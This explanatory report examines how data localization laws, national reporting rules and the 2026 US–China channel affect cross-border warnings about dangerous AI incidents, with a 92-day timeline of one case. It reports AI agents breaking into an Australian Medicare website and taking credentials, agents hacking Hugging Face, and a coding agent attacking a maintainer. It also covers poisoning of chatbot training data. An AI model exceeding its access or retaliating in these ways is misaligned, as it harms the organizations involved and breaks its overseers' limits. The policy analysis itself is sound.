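# Data localization and the cross-border reporting of dangerous AI incidents

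## What are AI incident reports and data localization laws?

An AI incident report is a notice that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, along with the facts its readers need to respond. A data localization law requires organizations to keep certain data inside a country or restricts its transfer abroad. Both can apply when an AI system does damage in more than one country. The company that notices the damage may keep the evidence in one country while the people who could limit the damage work in another. Whether localization laws then delay the warning depends on what the warning has to contain and which steps take the most time between the first sign of trouble and action abroad.

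### Incidents, near misses and misuse information

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes serious harm or breaches security. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe a clear case. A state-sponsored, Chinese-linked group called GTG-1002 used Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, until Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. (Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models.)

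A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software log in as a particular user. Criminals could have done a great deal of damage if they had found the database first.

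Misuse information is evidence, such as account details, requests and methods, that people are using an AI system to do harm. In the GTG-1002 case, it would include the accounts the group used, the instructions it gave Claude Code and the custom software it built around the tool.

Official vocabulary differs somewhat. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, separates actual harm ("incidents") from potential harm ("hazards") in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). Its broad definition of an incident, which the research blog beSpacific reproduces, covers breaches of labour and intellectual property law as well as injuries and disrupted infrastructure. Its closest term to a near miss is a "serious AI hazard", which techUK, a British trade association, explains as something that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. The match is loose,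 since a badly guarded model can be a hazard for months without a near miss.

### Why a warning has to cross a border

The most obvious reason to warn another country about an AI incident is that some of the victims are there, as they were in several countries during the GTG-1002 campaign. Another country may also run the same model, with the same fault. The Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites with links to Russian military intelligence (the GRU), published Kremlin-aligned disinformation so that AI companies would train on it. Gomez and colleagues cite an audit in which ten major chatbots repeated the network's narratives 33% of the time. A government that learned of this from one chatbot company had good reason to tell any country whose citizens used the other nine chatbots.

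The last reason is that an attack that worked in one country will often work in another. Similarly, somebody who steals a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) can run the model anywhere, without the developer's safeguards. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that countries gain from coordinating only if they learn of an incident early enough to contain or reduce the harm.

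Industry practice has no obvious category for a cross-border warning. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, described three activities in its slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency (NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a one-way notice to a designated authority within a fixed period after the event. Incident response is containing the damage as it happens. A cross-border warning is as urgent as incident response, but its recipients may be neither the company's own team nor its regulator. A company could therefore meet all of its home authority's requirements without warning a power company abroad.

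### What a report contains and who holds it

The alert is the short warning at the top of a report. For an espionage campaign, it might read: "Attackers are using an AI coding tool to break into energy companies. Companies in your country are among the targets." It needs no personal data. Whoever discovered the incident can write it, and so can any agency they told.

The level below the alert is the technical detail that others need to defend against a repeat: the internet addresses that attackers connect from, the flaw they exploited, the wording that got past a model's safeguards, and the fix. The developer's security staff usually hold most of this, and outside researchers and the victim's own defenders hold the rest. Some of it is dangerous to circulate, because a description that lets defenders recognize an attack can also let others copy it.

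The underlying records are the raw logs and files, including whole conversations, account registrations, payment details and copies of disks. The developer and its cloud provider hold records of what the model did, and victims hold records of what happened on their own networks. Most of the personal data and trade secrets are in these records.

Because of this division, nobody sees the whole incident. Gomez and colleagues call the problem "detection asymmetry": for most types of incident, only the developer can see the early stage, and developers have the least institutional incentive to report. The people who could measure the harm never see the event that caused it. The GRU's influence campaigns were one exception. Intelligence analysts, investigative journalists and media auditors pieced them together from the outside, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even perfect data sharing among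 developers would have missed the pattern.

### Five steps from discovery to action

The time it takes to deliver a useful warning can be divided into five steps: detection, the decision to report, sending, receipt by the right person, and action. A failure at any step makes the warning worthless. In one example of failure at the decision step, OpenAI's internal systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. An alert can also arrive at an office where nobody on duty understands it, or reach the right engineer at an organization that cannot fix the fault. The Frontier Model Forum's slides list the assumption that reporting mandates "substitute for response capability" as a common pitfall.

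Notification delay is the time between an organization's discovery of an incident and its first warning to those affected abroad. It includes the time spent deciding whether to warn them and the time spent sending the warning. A reporting penalty, which is the harm that other people's reactions, such as trade or travel bans, do to whoever reports, affects the decision. Localization laws mainly affect the sending, although a legal department's doubts about them can also prolong the decision.

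Some invented numbers show why the split matters. Suppose a company takes 60 days to notice an intrusion, 10 days to decide to tell anyone and 2 days to clear the transfer with its lawyers. Removing the legal step would cut the notification delay from 12 days to 10, and the total wait for a warning from 72 days to 70. If the company instead notices within an hour and decides within another, the same two-day legal step makes up nearly the whole wait.

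### Which incidents deserve an international warning

Someone taking the decision to report needs a rule for telling a grave incident from a minor one. Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the AI Governance Taskforce of the organization Arcadia Impact, built one from precedents in public health, finance, cybersecurity and aviation, and from existing AI rules. They began with 27 candidate considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

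1. **AI causation.** Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Does an existing exclusion, such as one for military use, take the case out?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control of the system?
4. **Pattern.** Does the event share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
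5. **Harm.** Has harm of a recognized type occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. **Cross-border propagation.** Does containing the harm require international coordination?
7. **Irreversible harm.** Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that affects other systems or countries?

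The flowchart has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. A case escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if it involves level 4 harm and spreads across borders.

The third criterion is unusual because it can be met before anyone is hurt. Gomez and colleagues justify this when three conditions all hold: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. Theft of model weights fits these conditions well. The developer sees the theft but not what the thief does next, and the eventual victims may not know about the theft. If the rule required confirmed harm, each side would be waiting for a fact that only the other has. The precedent is the International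 Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty that requires states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of dangerous outbreaks. Under the IHR, a single case of smallpox is enough to require notification. By contrast, most triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require harm to have occurred.

Acting early can cause false alarms, and the Frontier Model Forum warns in its slides against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. A short list of triggers for immediate reporting is a reasonable response, since it limits false alarms to cases where a late warning would be of little use.

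To test the criteria, the team applied them to ten documented incidents to see when each would have triggered them and on what evidence, then varied the facts. Five cases escalated: the GTG-1002 espionage, the GRU's fake-news campaigns, the Pravda network, the mass production of sexualized deepfakes with the chatbot Grok (about 6,700 images an hour at the peak), and psychological harm to chatbot users. Two were classed as alerts: the Moltbook database and an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

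The remaining three were discards, and two of these are uncomfortable. One was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. It presumably fell at the first criterion, which means that the framework will act on a weapons case before there is proof of harm but not before there is some proof of AI's role. That proof may take weeks to gather. The school shooting was a discard because the chatbot was a possible means of detection and not a cause, even though it is about as pure an example of a failed decision to report as one could find. (The third discard, military targeting software, fell under the scope exclusion.)

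The scoring was also less reliable than the tally suggests. The deepfake and psychological-harm cases escalated only because the fourth criterion combined many small events, and neither reached level 4 in any single category when the team applied the scale's numerical descriptors. The same people designed the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. So the exercise is decent evidence of where such rules miss incidents, but only weak evidence of how often they would judge a new case correctly.

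### Localization laws, blocking rules and sovereignty claims

Even when a company decides to warn others about an incident, the law may restrict what it can send. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint study by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, notes that "data localization" has no single accepted definition. Some analysts count only explicit requirements to store or process data within a country, while others also count transfer restrictions that have the same result in practice.

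The explicit requirements vary in strength. The mildest make a company keep a copy in the country but let it send other copies anywhere, as Sweden does with accounting records. Others allow transfers under stated conditions. The strictest forbid transfers or permit them case by case. A local-copy rule gives a company no reason to hold back a warning, but a ban on transfers might keep the underlying records, and perhaps some technical detail, from leaving the country.

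A blocking rule is a law that forbids giving data to foreign authorities without the home government's approval. It applies based on who receives the data, regardless of where the data is stored. ITIF's *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally* (2021) describes the conflict that can result, in which one country lawfully demands data that another prohibits a company from releasing.

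A sovereignty claim is a state's assertion that it alone decides who may see information or material from its territory. The claim need not rest on a statute. Canada's government has proposed to buy cloud services only from providers that no foreign law can compel to disclose the data without Canada's "prior written consent". Geist (2026), in *The Global Battle for Data Control*, interprets this as a direct response to the CLOUD Act, under which the United States claims legal access to data wherever it is stored.

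States have real reasons for such measures. OECD/WTO list five:

- privacy, so that personal data keeps its protection abroad
- access for regulators and auditors
- national security, which includes the security services' own access to data
- protection against digital attacks
- industrial policy, meaning the use of local data to build up local firms

Governments also localize data to give police easier access to it, because requests for evidence held in another country can be slow or fail. Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026) defend governments' freedom to act on these grounds in *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, and point out that the United States itself now bars transfers of bulk sensitive data to "countries of concern".

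ITIF, a think tank that opposes localization, replies that data security depends on encryption and competent administration, not on where the data is stored, and that a company remains subject to local law wherever it keeps its servers. Both points are sound, but they are weaker when a government is worried about a foreign court order, because the provider's nationality and the server's location can then determine who gets to read the files. ITIF also argues that localization often serves surveillance, citing Vietnam and Pakistan, and that it prevents firms from sharing the data they need to detect cyberattacks. Its evidence for the last claim is a prediction that an Indian financial regulation "would" have this effect, not a measured delay.

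The number of data localization laws depends on the definition. ITIF, which includes indirect restrictions, counted 144 measures in 62 countries in 2021, up from 67 in 35 countries in 2017. The OECD's *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures* counts only explicit requirements and found 100 in 40 countries by early 2023, more than two-thirds of which also prohibited transfers. Rangel and colleagues object to the broad definition, accusing industry of stretching the term to discredit data regulation in general. They say about 75% of all countries put some condition on sending data abroad.

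Newer figures are partial but show an increase. The OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation* reports that explicit localization measures in Southeast Asia rose from two in 2012 to 12 in 2023, ten of them of the strictest type. Geist's tally from April 2026 finds more than 30 countries in the US government's annual report on trade barriers, with references to cloud and data localization up by roughly half in a year. However, that report is a list of American complaints. It includes a Japanese subsidy for AI computing and omits the United States' own restrictions, so the OECD's count of a hundred, now almost four years old, is still the better global figure.

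Only 14% of explicit localization measures target personal data directly, according to OECD/WTO. Most apply to particular sectors, such as banking, government, telecommunications and cloud computing. A localization measure is therefore more likely to cover a bank's records of an AI-assisted break-in than a chatbot company's conversation logs, which are more likely to fall under privacy law. Removing names from a technical log does not always exempt it from restrictions on transfer abroad. In *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data*, López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz (2025) identified 124 measures that affect transfers of non-personal data and judged over half of them likely to hinder trade.

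## Does any rule or agreement require telling another country?

Almost no rule or agreement requires one country to tell another about a dangerous AI incident. Under European Union rules, some incident reports are passed from one member state to the others, and a Council of Europe treaty loosely commits its parties to exchange information. Otherwise, laws that oblige AI companies to report incidents require them to report only to a domestic regulator, and the agreements between governments are voluntary or unfinished.

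Suppose attackers use a Californian company's model to wreck the pumps of a water utility in Poland. The company's logs show that the attackers also asked the model about a utility in Brazil that runs the same pumps. Poland would need help with the damage, and Brazil would need a warning, ideally the same day.

### Who receives the first report, and how soon

The Polish attack comes under the EU's AI Act. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

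- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Wrecked pumps presumably qualify. A utility that attackers merely switched off for a day might not, because the disruption has to be irreversible.

The Act does not define "undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary document that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, counted from when it becomes aware that its model was involved. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days.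 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and none of the large Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories. Article 55 still applies to companies that did not sign, but without the fixed deadlines.

Article 73 of the Act sets a separate duty for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, or in the safety parts of regulated products. Their providers must report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 binds only the providers of these systems, so its deadlines are in effect postponed too. The amendment did not change Article 55. Until December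 2027, the provider of a faulty hiring tool therefore has no AI-specific reporting deadline in the EU, but the provider of the underlying model may have one.

| Rule | Applies from | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | August 2025 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 or August 2028, in effect | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
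| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2027 | 72 hours |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | November 2025 | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for other network operators |

California's SB 53 requires developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, except that a developer facing the 24-hour deadline must tell whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police. Its triggers are much narrower than the EU's. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law reserves that term for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars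 of damage. The remaining trigger is the only one that can be met before any harm occurs. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Polish attack would probably meet none of these conditions. The company would have to report it to the EU within two days but would not have to report it to California. A quiet theft of model weights would have to be reported to the EU within five days and, again, not to California, even though it is one of the few events that Gomez and colleagues would escalate internationally before anyone is hurt.

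The rules cover the Brazilian half of the case less well. Nobody has attacked the Brazilian utility yet, so it is at most the target of a near miss. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison showing that neither the EU regime nor SB 53 requires companies to report near misses. Neither adds up related incidents that are individually too small to count, and neither lets anyone escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The company might mention Brazil in its report on Poland, but the law does not require it to, even though this is the information another country could still act on.

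Starting in 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will cut the American deadline to 72 hours. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The federal arrangements of autumn 2026 mainly concern unreleased models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing in practice. Early access might help officials understand a later incident, but it does not oblige anyone to report one. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early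 November, so outsiders cannot rule out that it has an incident clause.

China has the shortest deadlines by far, although it wrote them for cybersecurity in general. Its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents cover anyone who runs a network or an online service in the country, including AI developers. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within an hour to the agency responsible for their sector and to the police. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. If the incident falls in the two most serious of four grades, that office must tell the CAC's headquarters within another hour, so the headquarters could know about a serious incident at a private AI company within five hours.

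The duty starts at the second-lowest grade, for example with a leak of more than a million people's personal data. Because it depends on damage to networks, systems or data, it would cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers, but would not obviously cover a chatbot that explains how to make a poison. A second set of rules, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services, partly covers cases like the chatbot. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must restrict the user, keep records and report to the authorities, though the measures don't set a fixed number of hours for reporting.

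### What a regulator may pass on

Within the EU, incident reports do cross national borders. Once Article 73 takes effect, a national authority must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident through an alert system for dangerous products that connects all the member states. Article 55 reports go directly to the Commission.

For the Polish utility, an older rule would probably work faster. The NIS2 directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. If the incident concerns other member states, the national authority must tell them and the EU's cybersecurity agency without undue delay, so Slovakia could hear about the attack within days. This duty is not specific to AI, but it depends on the victim noticing the attack,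 and the victim does not have the developer's logs.

Brazil is outside this system. Article 78, the AI Act's confidentiality rule, governs what the Commission may tell it. The rule requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and investigations. It expressly preserves their existing rights and duties to exchange information and circulate warnings, including across borders. It also lets them share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries "where necessary", if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

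A bare alert ("attackers are targeting this model of pump") contains nothing confidential, so the Commission could send it to Brazil at once. But the wording that got past the AI model's safeguards might be a trade secret, and it might also help other attackers. The Commission would need a confidentiality arrangement with Brazil before sending it, and negotiating one after the attack would take far too long. Article 78 governs what officials may share but does not require them to share anything, so an official who fears a lawsuit from the company can safely send nothing.

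California's law is more restrictive about who can receive reports. The Office of Emergency Services may forward an incident report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after giving serious weight to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The law does not list foreign governments, so a report would have to go to the federal government first, and no published rule requires federal officials to send it abroad. The law also exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the companies' identities removed, which is useful for research but will come far too late to serve as a warning.

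Under China's measures, reports go up to the national authorities, but the measures do not require the CAC to tell another government.

None of these reporting rules prevents the Californian company from calling the Brazilian utility directly. This is probably the fastest route for now, but it depends entirely on the company choosing to do so.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Like Brazil, most countries host no frontier developer, so they have to get their information from a foreign company or a foreign government. In principle, they could pass laws requiring foreign developers to report to them directly.

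Few have done so. Schwab and colleagues, most of them at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, read the primary legal texts of twenty "middle-power" jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. On incident reporting, they found 27 operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences, meaning cases where they looked for a particular kind of rule in a jurisdiction and established that it did not exist. Across all four areas they studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), only 22% of provisions were in binding law.

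Where a duty to report exists, it usually comes from older rules, such as those for banks or online platforms, and applies to the businesses those rules already covered. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the duties fall mostly on companies that use AI, not those that build the models. A Brazilian bank might therefore have to report an AI-related failure to its supervisor, while the developer, who alone saw the cause, has no duty to report to that supervisor. This may be changing, as Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for providers in the sample, but the drafts are not binding.

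The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, supports the same conclusion with a different sample. It scored 24 countries on public information available up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report lists cross-border information exchange and joint exercises among the most evident gaps. The two studies cover different countries and use different tests of readiness, so their figures can't be combined. Both still make it doubtful that a country receiving a foreign alert would usually be prepared to handle it.

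The EU's rules might help other countries indirectly. Many companies around the world adopted the EU's data protection rules because running two sets of systems cost too much. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether this can happen again with AI. Christoph argues that it will not, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving Europeans full documentation and others the legal minimum. Iradukunda argued the opposite a year earlier, saying that the measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, which makes the Code a global baseline for its signatories. Iradukunda may well be right about safeguards built into a model. But an incident report is paperwork, so a company that has already written one for the EU could send a copy to Brazil for almost nothing, or could just as easily not send it.

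### Shared forms and voluntary promises

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 items that a report can contain, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses the framework, but it does not bind any government or company. It specifies no event that triggers a report, no deadline and no recipient abroad. Its practical value is that a regulator can understand a foreign report sooner if the format is familiar. Governments still have to decide whether to write the framework into law and who should receive the reports.

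The closest thing to a treaty duty is Article 25 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), which obliges parties to exchange, "as appropriate", relevant information about significant effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks. A government could reasonably decide that damaged water pumps fall outside those three subjects. The article binds only states that ratify the convention, and it lets them judge when an exchange is appropriate. They also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. Participation is uneven too. Schwab and colleagues count five Latin American countries among the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text, and none from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia.

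Singapore has proposed a voluntary pilot. Such a pilot would bind only the participants, and only while they chose to stay, so its use would be to show what goes wrong when people send real reports.

Researchers disagree about how much voluntary schemes can achieve. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, a British think tank, argue that countries cannot coordinate meaningfully while private firms hold the data on what models can do and rivalry between states rules out binding commitments. They expect coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where it can build on existing institutions. Hodes expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared standards. Schwab and colleagues cite both views. The two are partly compatible, because it would be better to design a reporting form and choose contact offices before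 a crisis than during one. However, having a form and a contact office would not oblige anyone to make contact.

### The US–China incident channel

Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a duty for these two countries to tell each other about dangerous AI incidents would matter more than most. They reached an agreement in September 2026, but it does not create such a duty.

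In New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. According to an earlier Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the US also planned to involve companies directly by asking laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

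President Xi Jinping then visited Washington. On 25 September the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which describes the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced an agreement that evening, and Beijing did so the next day.

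The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), records an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI". Each text has only that one sentence on the channel. Both also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned "by November 2026" according to the White House and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese ministry.

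The difference in vocabulary is probably harmless but a little awkward. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it. Someone who read only the American version could think the channel covers only systems far beyond human ability. A definition of "incident" would have removed the doubt, but neither sentence contains one.

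Neither sentence sets a deadline, names an office or requires anyone to use the channel. Of the five steps from discovery to action, a working channel would speed up sending and receipt. The decision to report would still rest with a government that may find its own incident embarrassing. The American proposal at least had a threshold, but the sender would decide whether its own incident counted as a "national security event".

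Chinese commentators noticed the gaps quickly. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, explained them in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by citing people on the Chinese side of the talks, who said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to discuss the specifics in November. It argued that the mechanism could not remain a verbal agreement, and that the talks should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens when a side fails to report. It also called for the two governments to agree on a common scale of risk first, because they cannot apply the same reporting trigger if they mean different things by "major risk".

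This list is sensible, but the last item, a penalty for failing to report, is the hardest because someone has to detect the failure, and most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. There is a case for starting with fewer requirements. Officials who have used a channel for small matters are more likely to use it for a large one, and a government that faces punishment for a late report may prefer to send none. But without an agreed trigger for reporting, each side also has an easy excuse for staying silent, because no report is ever clearly due.

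The two governments may not have the same events in mind. 玉渊谭天 wrote about models that escape or go out of control. According to Nikkei, the American side wanted to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents. A direct line suits a runaway model fairly well, since both governments would want it contained, but it suits cyberattacks and misuse badly whenever one government suspects the other. For example, a Chinese state-sponsored group carried out the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, and an American official would have been unlikely to call Beijing about it.

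The November dialogue was supposed to fill in the details. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that President Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He did not say what would count as serious. A week later, public statements still did not show who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

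Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they considered guardrails a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not got into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. He did not mention the incident channel in his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

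It is unclear whether the separate dialogue took place. The two governments might count the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. However, on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. No public account of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December, and neither government has announced a trigger, a deadline or a contact point for the channel. Officials may have settled some of this privately. Two governments can use a channel without publishing its rules, but companies cannot prepare reports without knowing the threshold for reporting.

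Even if the channel were finished, it would not by itself require anyone to tell Poland or Brazil about an incident, because it is bilateral and the published sentences contain no promise to tell a third country.

### The Manchester Compact

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to seek a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

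Of the arrangements discussed here, Britain's proposal would cover the most countries with an explicit promise about incidents. It is only a proposal, so it binds nobody, and no other government has to respond to it. "Disclosure" could mean an alert to affected countries within hours or an annual public statement. Britain has not yet decided which events would require disclosure, who would receive the information, or whether states or companies would have to provide it.

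The G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant member can weaken the text, and the United States, its most important member, is reluctant. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global AI regulation in Shenzhen while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Trump might still accept a narrow promise to send alerts, since he has already accepted a similar channel with China, but he would probably reject a promise with deadlines and penalties.

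Britain would also be asking other countries for incident reporting that it does not yet require at home. A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is a particular problem for incident reporting because a government can pass on only what it knows, and without a domestic reporting duty it may learn of an incident at the same time as everyone else.

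## What delayed the warnings in the cross-border AI incidents of 2026?

Late detection and the companies' own choices explain most of the delay in the 2026 incidents that have a usable public record. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and 92 days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. OpenAI's explanation and the government's complaints concern a slow investigation and a badly chosen inbox, not a localization law, a blocking rule or a secrecy claim. The other cases are much less well documented, but they suggest the same causes.

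### Ninety-two days in the Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding them and gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of the agency Services Australia. Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's later account, according to which the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics but no individual patient's records.

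This happened on 18 June in the United States and at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Most of what is known about the Australian response comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, arranges them into a timeline. Counting in Australian dates gives the following breakdown:

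| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email's arrival to the first person reading it | 10 to 11 September | 1 |
| From the first reading to confirmation of the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 |
| From confirmation to the prime minister's office | 15 to about 19 September | 4 |
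| **Total** | | **92** |

(Some press reports count 84 days from the breach to the email instead of 83, because they use the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.)

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but may have found it somewhat earlier. In that case, detection took slightly less than 54 days, and the company held the information for slightly more than 29. Detection accounts for almost 60% of the total delay, the 29-day notification delay for just under a third, and the Australian government's own handling for about 10%. Sending the warning added almost no delay, since it took only as long as sending an email.

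### Why OpenAI took 54 days to notice

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because of another incident. In July its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI then began to search billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims. If the Hugging Face incident had not happened, or had happened in October, the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

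The review found activity affecting three more Australian bodies: the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. These cases look milder. At the Institute, for example, the agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material they downloaded seems to have been public.

Services Australia did not notice the intrusion either, although it happened on the agency's own website. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, thought the main lesson was how long both sides took to detect the intrusion. Sharma added that if one of the best-resourced laboratories cannot see its own agent doing this in real time, other organizations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

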